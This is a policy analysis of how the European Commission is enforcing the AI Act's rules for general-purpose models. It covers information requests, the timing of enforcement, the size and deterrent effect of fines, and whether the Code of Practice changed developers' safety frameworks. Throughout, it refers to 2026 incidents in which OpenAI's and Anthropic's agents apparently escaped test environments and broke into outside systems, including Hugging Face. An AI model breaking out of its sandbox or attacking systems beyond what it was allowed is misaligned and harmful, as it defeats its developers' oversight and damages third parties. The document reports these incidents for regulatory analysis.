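The other requests concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that they went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. On 1 September the Commission confirmed requests to more than 30 companies, but Boursorama reports that this figure covered both subjects, so the total is unclear. The Commission didn't name the recipients or say where they were based.

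The Office sent the request to the companies in the copyright group because they had neither published a summary nor talked to it, after a year in which they could have done either. Mätzler describes the Office's approach during that year as very cooperative. The safety questions are weaker evidence of suspicion, because the Office apparently sent them to leading developers in general.

### October's speeches and November's questions

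On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reported that one question in the requests was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In its August letters, the Commission therefore asked about the weakness behind the summer's break-ins, even if it didn't ask about the break-ins themselves.

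She also spoke about incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico. Around the same time, she said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, although she thought such warnings might be partly marketing (AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The Commission had not tried to keep any model off the market.

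On 14 October Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had sent requests for information, but she named no companies. Euronews reported the same day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Punto Informatico wrote that she had confirmed this investigation. In the passage of the speech that Constantin quotes, she confirms only the requests. These could fairly be called an investigation in ordinary English, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. The Scientific Panel's meeting cannot have prompted the first requests, which were already six weeks old, although Punto Informatico suggested that it had.

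The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the incidents, though sources disagree about when. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, wrote that the Commission "reached out" to both companies in October. Virkkunen told journalists during Web Summit in Lisbon that the specific questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November (ECO).

November is the better supported date for the formal request. Virkkunen gave that date herself, and it fits the report by the French technology site KultureGeek (2026) of two requests to each company, one general and one about the incidents. Bloomberg's wording could also describe an informal approach in October, or its sources may have been thinking of the month when the press first named the two companies.

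Uuk reported that the Commission asked the companies how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how they had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The answers could become some of the best evidence on whether the rules constrain developers, because each company has to describe its changes and can be fined for a misleading answer. However, the break-ins alone could explain the changes.

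The questions of 6 November came 98 days after the official's remark about a formal follow-up. The August requests had covered some of the same topics, and the two companies had been supplying information voluntarily. Still, in its first week with the power to demand an answer, the Office could have asked how many incidents there had been and whether any were in Europe.

No source reports that the Commission asked Google or Meta similar questions about incidents, although Virkkunen said in Lisbon that other companies had also had them. Such questions to Meta would be interesting because it hasn't signed the Code.

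### What is confirmed, and what may come next

KultureGeek reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November, 18 days after the questions. On 4 December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, and the Commission has stated no other position publicly.

The rest of Bloomberg's report comes from unnamed people, who said the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though it might wait until January. The two accounts are compatible, since the Commission can assess replies while preparing a case. But the people said that the date could slip, and officials could still find the replies good enough. Opening proceedings would mean the Commission had decided the case was worth pursuing, not that either company had broken the law.

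An evaluation looks less imminent. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before starting one. Uuk mentions no planned evaluation in his summary of the Board's 18 November meeting, and he expects the next meeting in early March. This is only weak evidence, because the Office might consult the Board in writing or keep a plan confidential.

It's also uncertain how much an evaluation would add to the case about the summer's incidents. The Commission needs to know how the companies isolated their tests, what their staff expected the models to do and when they noticed that something had gone wrong. It could learn this better from internal records than from new tests of the models. An evaluation would be more useful for finding out whether the models could do the same again, and for meeting the condition in Article 93 for requiring better safeguards.

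### Is this slow?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, offers the closest comparison. The Commission enforces it against the largest platforms with similar powers: requests for information, formal proceedings, binding commitments and fines.

The DSA began to apply to those platforms in late August 2023. The Commission sent its first formal request, to the social network X, about seven weeks later, on 12 October. It opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, almost ten weeks after the request. It issued its first fine, €120 million against X, on 5 December 2025, almost 26 months after the request.

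The Commission started faster under the AI Act, sending its first requests about three weeks after its powers began. It has been slower to open formal proceedings, and had not done so by 4 December, more than 14 weeks after those requests. But only four weeks had passed since the incident questions of 6 November, and measured from then, proceedings in December or early January would come about as quickly as they did for X.

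The Commission has moved at roughly its usual speed. If the rest of the case also took as long as the one against X, the first fine under the AI Act would come in late 2028. It might take longer, because a case under Article 55 would depend on documents inside the companies and on a disputed reading of the Act's scope. The X fine concerned the platform's misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, which outsiders could largely examine. But the Commission now has more experience, including with AI. Help Net Security noted that it opened a DSA investigation into X over its Grok tool in January 2026.

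Another DSA case went much faster. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos. The Commission asked for information on 17 April, opened proceedings five days later and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within two days. It then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August, less than four months after its request for information.

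TikTok was giving up a minor feature, and a frontier developer would fight much harder to keep its main model on sale. But OpenAI and Anthropic could offer commitments far less disruptive than withdrawing a model, such as isolating hacking tests from the internet and letting outsiders check the isolation. They would probably want to do much of this anyway. Once the Commission had made the commitments binding, the companies could no longer quietly drop them when a release was late.

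Such a settlement could do more for safety than a fine in 2028. Anthropic had a successor to Mythos 5 within about three months of publishing the model's system card, so a decision that takes two years would concern a model that few people still use. But a settlement would probably leave open whether the Act covers a model under development, so the next company could raise the same objection.

### Dialogue or the full range of powers

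In July, before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to ask them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". According to Soares, they argued that the regime would lose credibility if the Commission did not impose penalties when they were justified. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". The six-month period ends on 2 February 2027, so proceedings in December or January would fall just within it.

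The November open letter asking for more capacity to check companies' claims also dealt with enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter, which was sent to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. According to Uuk, the signatories wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. Heads of government don't run enforcement, so the most they could give the Commission was political backing, which may matter if it expects American retaliation.

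An official told Soares that the Commission prefers "constructive dialogue" with the companies. There are practical reasons for this. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public, and a company that expects to be punished for disclosing an incident may consult its lawyers before disclosing another. The Office also has few staff, and losing a court case over the Act's scope would weaken every later request. The risk is that companies learn they can give incomplete answers for months without being penalised.

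The Act provides for a structured dialogue before each of the main steps, and binding commitments can only result from such a dialogue, so the choice is less stark than the letters suggest. So far the Office has sent formal requests when informal contact produced too little. It sent them to the companies that published no training-data summary, and to OpenAI and Anthropic after their voluntary documents fell short. If it keeps to that practice, poor answers to the November questions should lead to an evaluation or formal proceedings, and another round of questions would suggest that the critics were right.

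## Would the fines deter a frontier developer?

The largest fine the Commission can impose on a big frontier developer is about 11 days' revenue. That is probably enough to stop a company from skipping an outside test to save money. It is less likely to stop a company from releasing a valuable model two weeks too early, because EU fines usually come years later and are far below the legal maximum.

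### What Article 101 allows

Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 101* gives as amended in July 2026, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, did at least one of four things:

- broke a relevant provision of the Act, such as Article 55;
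- failed to comply with a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is the same for all four violations, so a company could be fined as much for a misleading answer as for the conduct it was trying to hide. Article 101 doesn't make clear whether a company that did both would face one cap or two.

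The fines cover negligence, which matters because developers don't always know what their own agents are doing. A company can be fined for a problem it didn't know about if a careful developer would have looked for it and found it.

When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also take account of commitments the company made in the Code of Practice. A signatory would argue that signing should reduce its fine. The Commission might answer that breaking a written promise makes the breach worse, and the wording allows both arguments.

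The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, companies can also challenge the Commission's other decisions under the Act. A developer could therefore be in court over an order to change its safeguards long before it faced a fine.

The Commission apparently can't impose daily penalties on model providers. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists what the Commission must consider in setting an amount, and the Commission's procedural rules mention such payments when they set time limits. But neither text empowers the Commission to impose them or sets a rate, and the words may be left over from another law.

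The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest online platforms, provides for daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). At that rate, the total would take 219 days to reach 3 per cent of a year's turnover, so the AI Act's single fine isn't small by comparison. But with a daily penalty, a company saves money for each day sooner that it complies. Under the AI Act, a developer that ignored an order would face another set of proceedings and perhaps another fine, though a longer breach could make that fine larger.

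### How much the maximum comes to

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the previous year's revenue, or about 11 days' worth. If revenue has since grown *g*-fold, the maximum is about 11/*g* days of current revenue. A company that has tripled its revenue would take in that amount in less than four days.

The €15 million floor matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3 per cent of €500 million is €15 million. A company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to 7.5 per cent of its turnover, or 27 days' revenue. The smallest frontier developers therefore face the highest maximum fine relative to their turnover.

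Here are approximate caps for a fine imposed in December 2026, based on turnover in 2025 and converted at $1.14 to the euro:

| Company | Turnover in 2025 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | About €350 billion, rounded | About €10.5 billion |
| OpenAI | About €11.4 billion (rough estimate) | About €340 million |
| Anthropic | About €4 billion (rough estimate) | About €120 million |
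| Mistral AI | Below €500 million (estimate) | €15 million |

The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic could easily be wrong by a fifth, which would change the cap by the same proportion. The figure for Google assumes that the Commission would count the turnover of the whole group, as it does in competition cases. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, so Google might argue for a smaller figure.

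These amounts are lower than press reports about AI companies' revenue might suggest, because those reports often give a run rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. A company that took in €2 billion in December has a run rate of €24 billion, even if it booked only €13 billion over the year. The cap on its fine would be based on the €13 billion, which makes it €390 million rather than €720 million.

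The caps for OpenAI and Anthropic will probably rise a great deal in 2027, when they will be based on turnover in 2026. Article 101 refers to the preceding year without specifying which event it must precede, but the EU courts read a similar phrase in competition law as the year before the decision to impose a fine. If they read Article 101 the same way, a slow investigation of a growing company would raise the maximum fine.

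### When is breaking the rules worth the risk?

The usual economic account of deterrence is that a company will obey a rule if the expected fine exceeds what it would gain from breaking the rule:

probability of a fine × size of the fine > gain from the breach

Suppose that a developer has a new model ready to sell, but its safeguards need two more weeks of work to comply with Article 55. Its older models stay on sale during the delay, so it loses only some of its income. If *s* is the profit lost on each day of delay, as a share of the company's total daily revenue, then the delay costs 14*s* days' revenue. The maximum fine is about 11/*g* days' revenue. Waiting becomes the cheaper choice when the probability of a fine is above:

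14*s* ÷ (10.95/*g*) = 1.28 × *s* × *g*

If the delay costs a tenth of daily revenue and the company isn't growing, this comes to 13 per cent. For a company that has tripled its revenue in a year, it comes to 38 per cent. That calculation assumes that the Commission decides in the year of the breach. If the decision comes later and revenue keeps tripling, the cap is higher and the company needs less of a threat to make it wait:

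| When the Commission decides | Turnover that sets the cap | Probability needed, no growth | Probability needed, revenue triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the breach | Year before the breach | 13% | 38% |
| One year later | Year of the breach | 13% | 13% |
| Two years later | Year after the breach | 13% | 4% |

These figures are based on three assumptions that favour the Commission: that it imposes the maximum fine, that a euro paid in two years costs the company as much as one paid today, and that the delay costs only a tenth of daily revenue. The last is the most doubtful, because a two-week delay could cost far more if a rival releases first and keeps the customers. If the delay would cost more than 11 days' revenue, a developer that isn't growing would gain by breaking the rule even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine.

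Nobody knows the probability of a fine, and it must vary with the breach. It is probably fairly high for a company that ignored its own framework, but it may well be below even 4 per cent for one that chose a thin safety margin and gave a plausible reason.

Fines are a stronger deterrent when compliance is cheap. Suppose a company could save €5 million by not hiring outside evaluators. With a cap of €340 million, the saving isn't worth the risk if the probability of the maximum fine is above 1.5 per cent. That threshold falls to 0.05 per cent with Alphabet's cap, but rises to 33 per cent for Mistral, because the saving would be a third of its cap. The fines should therefore do more to make large developers write their documents and run their tests than to make them hold back a model.

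### What other EU fines suggest

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting app developers. Xinhua reported that this was the largest penalty on a single company under that law, exceeding the 2025 fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Google's fines came to about 0.25 per cent of Alphabet's turnover, or less than a day's revenue.

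If the Commission fined a frontier developer the same share of its turnover, the fine would be about a twelfth of the maximum under Article 101. That would make all the probabilities in the last table about 12 times as high. The 13 per cent would become more than 150 per cent, so even a certain fine wouldn't make the two-week delay worthwhile. In the case most favourable to the Commission, 4 per cent would become about 50 per cent. The Commission could reasonably treat a model that might help someone build a weapon as more serious than the order of search results and set a larger fine, but it would have no precedent under the AI Act for doing so.

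The fines have also been slow. *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) dates the start of the Google investigation to March 2024, 28 months before the fine. Appeals can then take much longer. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.343 billion over restrictions on makers of Android phones. The EU's General Court cut the fine by about 5 per cent in 2022, and the Court of Justice dismissed the last appeal in July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision.

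It isn't clear that large fines change what companies do. The Commission began a competition case in 2010 over Google's placement of its own services in search results, and in 2017 fined it €2.42 billion for favouring its shopping service. Google later redesigned its results to make comparison sites more prominent, as Kirkwood notes, so the pressure had some effect. But in 2026 the Commission found, under a new and broader law, that Google was still favouring its own services, including shopping.

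More recently, Google had begun testing new ways to display its own services, which the Commission called "substantial progress", according to IO+'s *Google ordered to pay €890M in EU antitrust ruling* (2026). The Commission had found Google's earlier offers insufficient and given it more time to improve them, so Google made these changes while negotiating with the Commission under threat of a fine.

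The Commission also gave Google 60 days to comply with its orders. After that, it could impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €48 million a day based on Alphabet's 2025 turnover. At that rate, the penalties would exceed the original fine within 19 days. Xinhua reports the legal limit correctly, but *EU Commission fines Google $1.02B over Digital Markets Act breaches* (Taştan Sevinç, 2026) gives it as 5 per cent of total turnover.

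An order can work faster than a fine. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, giving users more information about their data, and letting them object to its use in training. The authority acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of turnover. It did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the €15 million fine in court.

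TikTok's case under the Digital Services Act was similar. It gave up its rewards programme within days of a threat from the Commission, while the first fine under that law took more than two years. But OpenAI and TikTok both gave up fairly little, so neither case shows how a developer would respond to an order that kept its best model off the market.

### What the formula leaves out

Losing access to the EU market could cost more than the fine. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and the Commission took all its models off the market there, the lost revenue would equal the maximum fine after 55 days. The lost profit would be smaller because the company would also spend less on computing, but it might lose customers permanently.

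Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement, as in the early days of the GDPR. He thought an order to stop using a system until it was shown to comply might hurt more than a single fine. By early December the Commission had not announced any corrective orders or fines.

A finding against a developer could also damage its reputation, especially among business customers. A bank or hospital that builds on a model has its own regulators, and might struggle to defend buying from a company that the Commission had called negligent. It could demand evidence of compliance in its contract, perhaps as soon as the Commission opened proceedings. For a developer that sells mainly to businesses, losing a few large contracts could cost more than a modest fine. However, repeated EU fines have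 not driven most people away from Google, and customers who depend on a model may not have a good alternative.

The people who decide to release a model don't pay the fine. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers but not their executives, and doesn't let it disqualify directors. An executive may be rewarded for a successful launch and leave the company before the Commission decides. A founder with a large shareholding has more to lose, but a fine of 11 days' revenue may have little effect on the value of a company that investors expect to grow for years.

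Finally, developers do care about safety, though the formula implies they don't. A safety team can make a stronger case to its managers with a binding rule than with a company promise, even if the managers think a fine is unlikely. This effect could be substantial, but it would come as much from the legal duty as from the size of the penalty.

### How long did companies have without fines?

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned, but the Commission couldn't fine companies for breaking them until a year later, and it promised to be lenient in the meantime. On 4 July 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had answered calls to postpone the law by telling journalists that it had "no grace period", DAC Beachcroft reported.

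That leniency also gave developers a reason to sign the Code. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* said that the Commission first proposed a grace period in private meetings with developers and acknowledged it only after the press found out. When the Commission published the Code on 10 July, a source told Euronews (2025) that signatories wouldn't have to comply fully by 2 August.

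The promise was meant for signatories that needed more time, for instance to put cybersecurity measures in place. In later guidance, the European Commission recognised that companies using other methods to comply might also need time, especially for the more complex duties. It expected them to carry out simple duties immediately, such as notifying it that they were training a systemic-risk model. The promise therefore covered a company still building better defences against theft in early 2026, but not one that had never told the Commission about its model.

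Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, and the European Commission accepts that later releases from the same large pre-training run may get the same extension. Until then, a developer can't be in breach of Article 55 for such a model, so it can't be fined for a breach. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to work out which of their models qualify for the extension and to document their reasons.

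The European Commission has been able to impose fines for newer models since August 2026, but it calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where discussions aren't enough. A developer can therefore expect a chance to correct most breaches before it faces a fine. This weakens the deterrent against a first breach, since the company may lose little by waiting for the Commission to object. The deterrent against continuing after an objection is stronger, because the Commission then has a record of having raised the problem.

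### Can the Commission fine companies for July?

The attack on Hugging Face came about three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence", according to Soares. Anthropic's break-ins also became known before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect.

The Commission could argue that it can fine companies for conduct before 2 August 2026. Article 55 was already binding in July 2026 for models released since August 2025, so a fine would punish a company for breaking a rule that it had to follow at the time. The five-year time limit in the Commission's procedural rules doesn't exclude this earlier conduct. On this view, legislators delayed the Commission's enforcement powers without exempting earlier breaches from fines.

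OpenAI and Anthropic have a strong argument that the Commission can't fine them for their conduct in July 2026, when the Act's duties applied but its fines for model providers did not. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and the EU courts have applied similar principles to competition fines. The procedural rules can limit how long the Commission has to impose a fine, but they can't give it a power over earlier conduct that the Act didn't. The companies could also cite the leniency that the Commission promised signatories, but that promise was of time to put the Code into practice, which hardly covers every careless test.

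The companies probably have the better argument about breaches that ended before 2 August. A court might disagree, but the Commission would take a considerable risk by building its first case on those breaches.

The Commission could more safely fine a breach that continued after that date. If, in August, a developer still hadn't properly assessed what its agents might do in a hacking test, or still had inadequate security, the Commission could fine it for the period from 2 August onwards. The July attack would then be evidence of the weakness rather than the conduct being punished. The Commission would need to find out when each company fixed its problems, and its questions to both companies about changes to risk assessment and security could help establish this. Fixing everything in July rather than October might spare a company a fine. The Commission would still have to show that the Act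 covered the models involved.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* linked the Commission's planned proceedings to the summer's incidents, so officials presumably think they have a way around the problem of dates.

OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission in November, when Article 101 fully applied, so that problem doesn't affect their answers. If either company intentionally or negligently gave a misleading account of what happened in July, the Commission could fine it for the answer, even if it could never do so for the attack.

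## Has the Code of Practice changed what developers do?

The Code of Practice has changed what some developers write. Since July 2025, several have begun to write about risks that they used to leave out, and OpenAI has published a document that follows the Code's procedure closely. There is much less public evidence that the Code changed how developers test or protect their models. When developers held models back in 2026, they gave reasons other than the Code.

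### What developers were doing before

In July 2025, Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared the Code's third draft with what companies had already published, in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. They searched the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to the measures under all 16 commitments for systemic-risk models. For most measures, they found quotations from at least five companies.

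Most of the draft therefore had a precedent somewhere. This is good evidence that companies could do what the draft asked, but not that a typical company was already doing it. Five companies out of a dozen might have written something about a measure while the other seven wrote nothing. A relevant passage may also fall well short of what the measure requires, and the researchers say that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance.

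SaferAI's ratings give a better idea of how far a typical company was from the best practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best company scored 34 per cent and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

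Precedents were common for testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that many frameworks described dangerous-capability tests, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and analysis of how people might misuse it. Some of SaferAI's criteria resemble provisions of the Code, and the scores on these show where precedents were scarce:

- No company scored above 10 per cent for a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet.
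- Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate.
- No company published the probability and severity of the harms in its risk scenarios.
- The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

These scores measure what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had promised in its framework to share test results. Other companies may do more than they publish.

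### What changed, company by company

The clearest example of change is the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI published on 28 May 2026. It is the public summary of the framework that the Code requires OpenAI to have, and also the framework that California's SB 53 requires. Its headings follow the Code's process almost step by step, from identifying systemic risks to deciding whether they are acceptable, writing Model Reports and assigning responsibility.

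OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Its new document covers harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks, but in little depth. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", publishes no tiers for this risk, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The framework does not meet the Code's requirements on manipulation unless the full version sent to the AI Office contains measurable tiers.

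OpenAI goes further on the other three risks. It says it estimates the probability and severity of harm, as the Code requires, but doesn't give the estimates. It describes its tiers in words. One tier, for example, is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI says it sets in advance the test scores that indicate each tier. As part of its safety margin, it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier when it couldn't rule that out.

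It is harder to tell how much of this is new practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to "specific regulatory obligations", so some of the text probably restates older practice for regulators.

The document also describes a plan for staff to assess incident reports, investigate causes and work out which authorities to tell. The plan may have helped after the attack on Hugging Face about six weeks later, but only once somebody noticed that OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible.

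Anthropic has also separated its legal compliance documents from its own policy. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code as rules that require safety frameworks, and said it meets them through documents including the compliance framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes itself as voluntary. It provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports but no longer includes the commitment to pause.

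Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy rather than its compliance framework because they considered the older policy more comprehensive. So the framework, which Anthropic wrote for regulators, seems to have contained less than the policy it already had.

The Code might have made a large difference to security at Anthropic. According to Campos, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company changed its security standard so that it no longer covered insider threats. He suspected that Anthropic had found this protection harder to build than it expected. Two months later, the Code included insiders among the attackers that every signatory must defend against, so to comply, Anthropic would have to defend against the threats it had just excluded.

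Outsiders can't tell whether the Code has changed what developers do. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) doesn't grade companies' investment in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Companies had room to improve on this. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did worst on securing model weights.

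Google DeepMind updated its framework on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the EU duties began, and added harmful manipulation to its list of risks. Stelling and colleagues found that Google was the only one of the 12 companies to cover all four risk areas they looked for, but it scored only 20 per cent overall and 12 per cent for governance. Google added little about who decides how to respond to the risks, and it left itself a lot of discretion with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

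xAI's framework moved the other way. A draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version of 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the duties began. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI had signed the chapter of the Code that requires measurable tiers. In June 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute still found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release.

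Mistral promised a safety framework at Seoul and later signed the Code, but it had not published a framework by June 2026. This isn't necessarily a breach, because a public summary isn't always compulsory. Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework without publishing it. It could also argue that none of its newer models is covered.

The evidence on Microsoft doesn't allow a comparison over time. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 18 per cent, with 28 per cent for safeguards and 7 per cent for identifying risks, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade the company.

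### The grades in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers used evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, covering topics from testing to whistleblowing. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five of the nine companies also answered a survey. Each company's overall grade is an average of its grades in six areas.

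| Company | SaferAI framework score, 2025 | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety framework grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | D | D+ | C- |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | D |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F | F |

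SaferAI's scores for Anthropic and OpenAI are a baseline, because the frameworks it scored were older than the final Code. The Google, Meta and xAI frameworks it scored were slightly newer, so those scores could reflect the Code's influence. METR has also compared company frameworks, but it described their common elements without scoring them.

The institute's grades give little sign that signatories improved as enforcement approached. Of the four signatories graded in both editions, two stayed level and two fell. Campos had expected significant effects by mid-2026 and guessed that companies would have to fulfil about three-quarters of the commitments by then. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the results as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

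However, the grades are an imprecise measure of the Code's effect. They also cover matters outside the Code, such as military contracts and lawsuits over suicides, and the institute added two indicators on such matters in 2026. Another indicator is whether a company has signed the Code, so signing can raise a grade even if nothing else changes. A company also gets no credit for a Model Report that only the AI Office can read.

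The reviewers found that the leading companies had documented tests and arrangements with outside testers, and they considered OpenAI's coverage of risks the broadest. But almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and some companies pay the outsiders who test their models. No company had run a trial measuring how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This timing may satisfy a duty to test before release, but it would be harder to reconcile with the Code's commitment to determine that the risks are acceptable before using a model internally.

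### Did the Code cause the changes?

The dates suggest that different companies responded to different laws. Google added manipulation to its framework a week before California's governor signed SB 53, so that law can hardly have been the main reason. Anthropic published its compliance framework in the month before SB 53 took effect, which suggests that it was working to California's deadline. OpenAI's document came five months after SB 53 took effect and nine weeks before the Commission could impose fines. It may have relied on its Preparedness Framework in California until then, and written the new document when the EU deadline was close.

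None of this rules out other causes. Google might have added manipulation to its framework anyway, since its researchers had tested models for persuasion in 2024. Companies could also have responded to the Code's published drafts before the final version came out in July 2025. But the Seoul promises, which fell due in February, are a simpler explanation for the burst of new frameworks early that year.

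Meta hasn't signed the Code, while xAI has. In winter 2025 both had a D, and Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reported that they were among the companies with the worst grades. Six months later Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. xAI's score was lowered partly by an F for current harms, where reviewers cited sexualised images made with Grok. But even with a C in that area, xAI would have scored at most 0.98 points, against Meta's 1.32.

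Comparing two companies isn't enough to conclude that signing is useless. xAI might have done worse without the Code, and Article 55 binds Meta as well. Meta's additions are more informative than its grade. In July 2025 its framework left out loss of control. A year later the reviewers credited it with provisions on loss of control and with more internal and external testing, but it still had no evaluations for manipulation. California's SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control but doesn't mention manipulation, so Meta's changes fit that law better than the Code. Google and OpenAI, which signed the Code, both added manipulation.

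EU law may also have affected where Meta offers its models. Campos said in August 2025 that Meta had added a condition to one model's download page that amounted to telling people not to deploy it in the EU. He expected the AI Office to reject this as a way of complying. If the rules led Meta to add the condition, they changed where it offered the model without changing how safe the model was.

The wording of OpenAI's framework allows a finer comparison, because some of it comes from each law:

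| In OpenAI's framework | Required by the Code? | In SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation as a risk | Yes | No |
| Estimates of the probability and severity of harm | Yes | Not explicitly |
| A record of what would overturn the decision to accept a risk | Yes | No |
| A definition of severe harm that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No | Yes, and it counts serious injuries too |
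| Internal use, in some cases, where a model gets round oversight | Yes, and more broadly | Yes |
| A procedure for reporting serious incidents | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows are the best public evidence that the Code has had an effect. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework a year earlier, and the Code gave it a reason to bring the subject back, which SB 53 did not. The effect may still be small, since OpenAI mostly states that it hasn't worked out what to do about manipulation.

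Similar wording in a company's policy and the Code is weaker evidence of the Code's influence when the Code took the practice from the companies. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it said that the frameworks the Code requires "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy. If both that policy and the Code have capability thresholds, the Code probably copied them from the policy.

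The companies give the law as a reason for writing their documents. OpenAI says that it wrote its framework to explain how it fulfils its regulatory obligations and to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It is vaguer about whether the law changed its conduct. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had strengthened its approach to safety and security "in line with the EU framework". This could mean that the law prompted the changes or only that they are consistent with it. The Commission's powers began two days later, so OpenAI would have wanted European regulators to think that the law prompted them.

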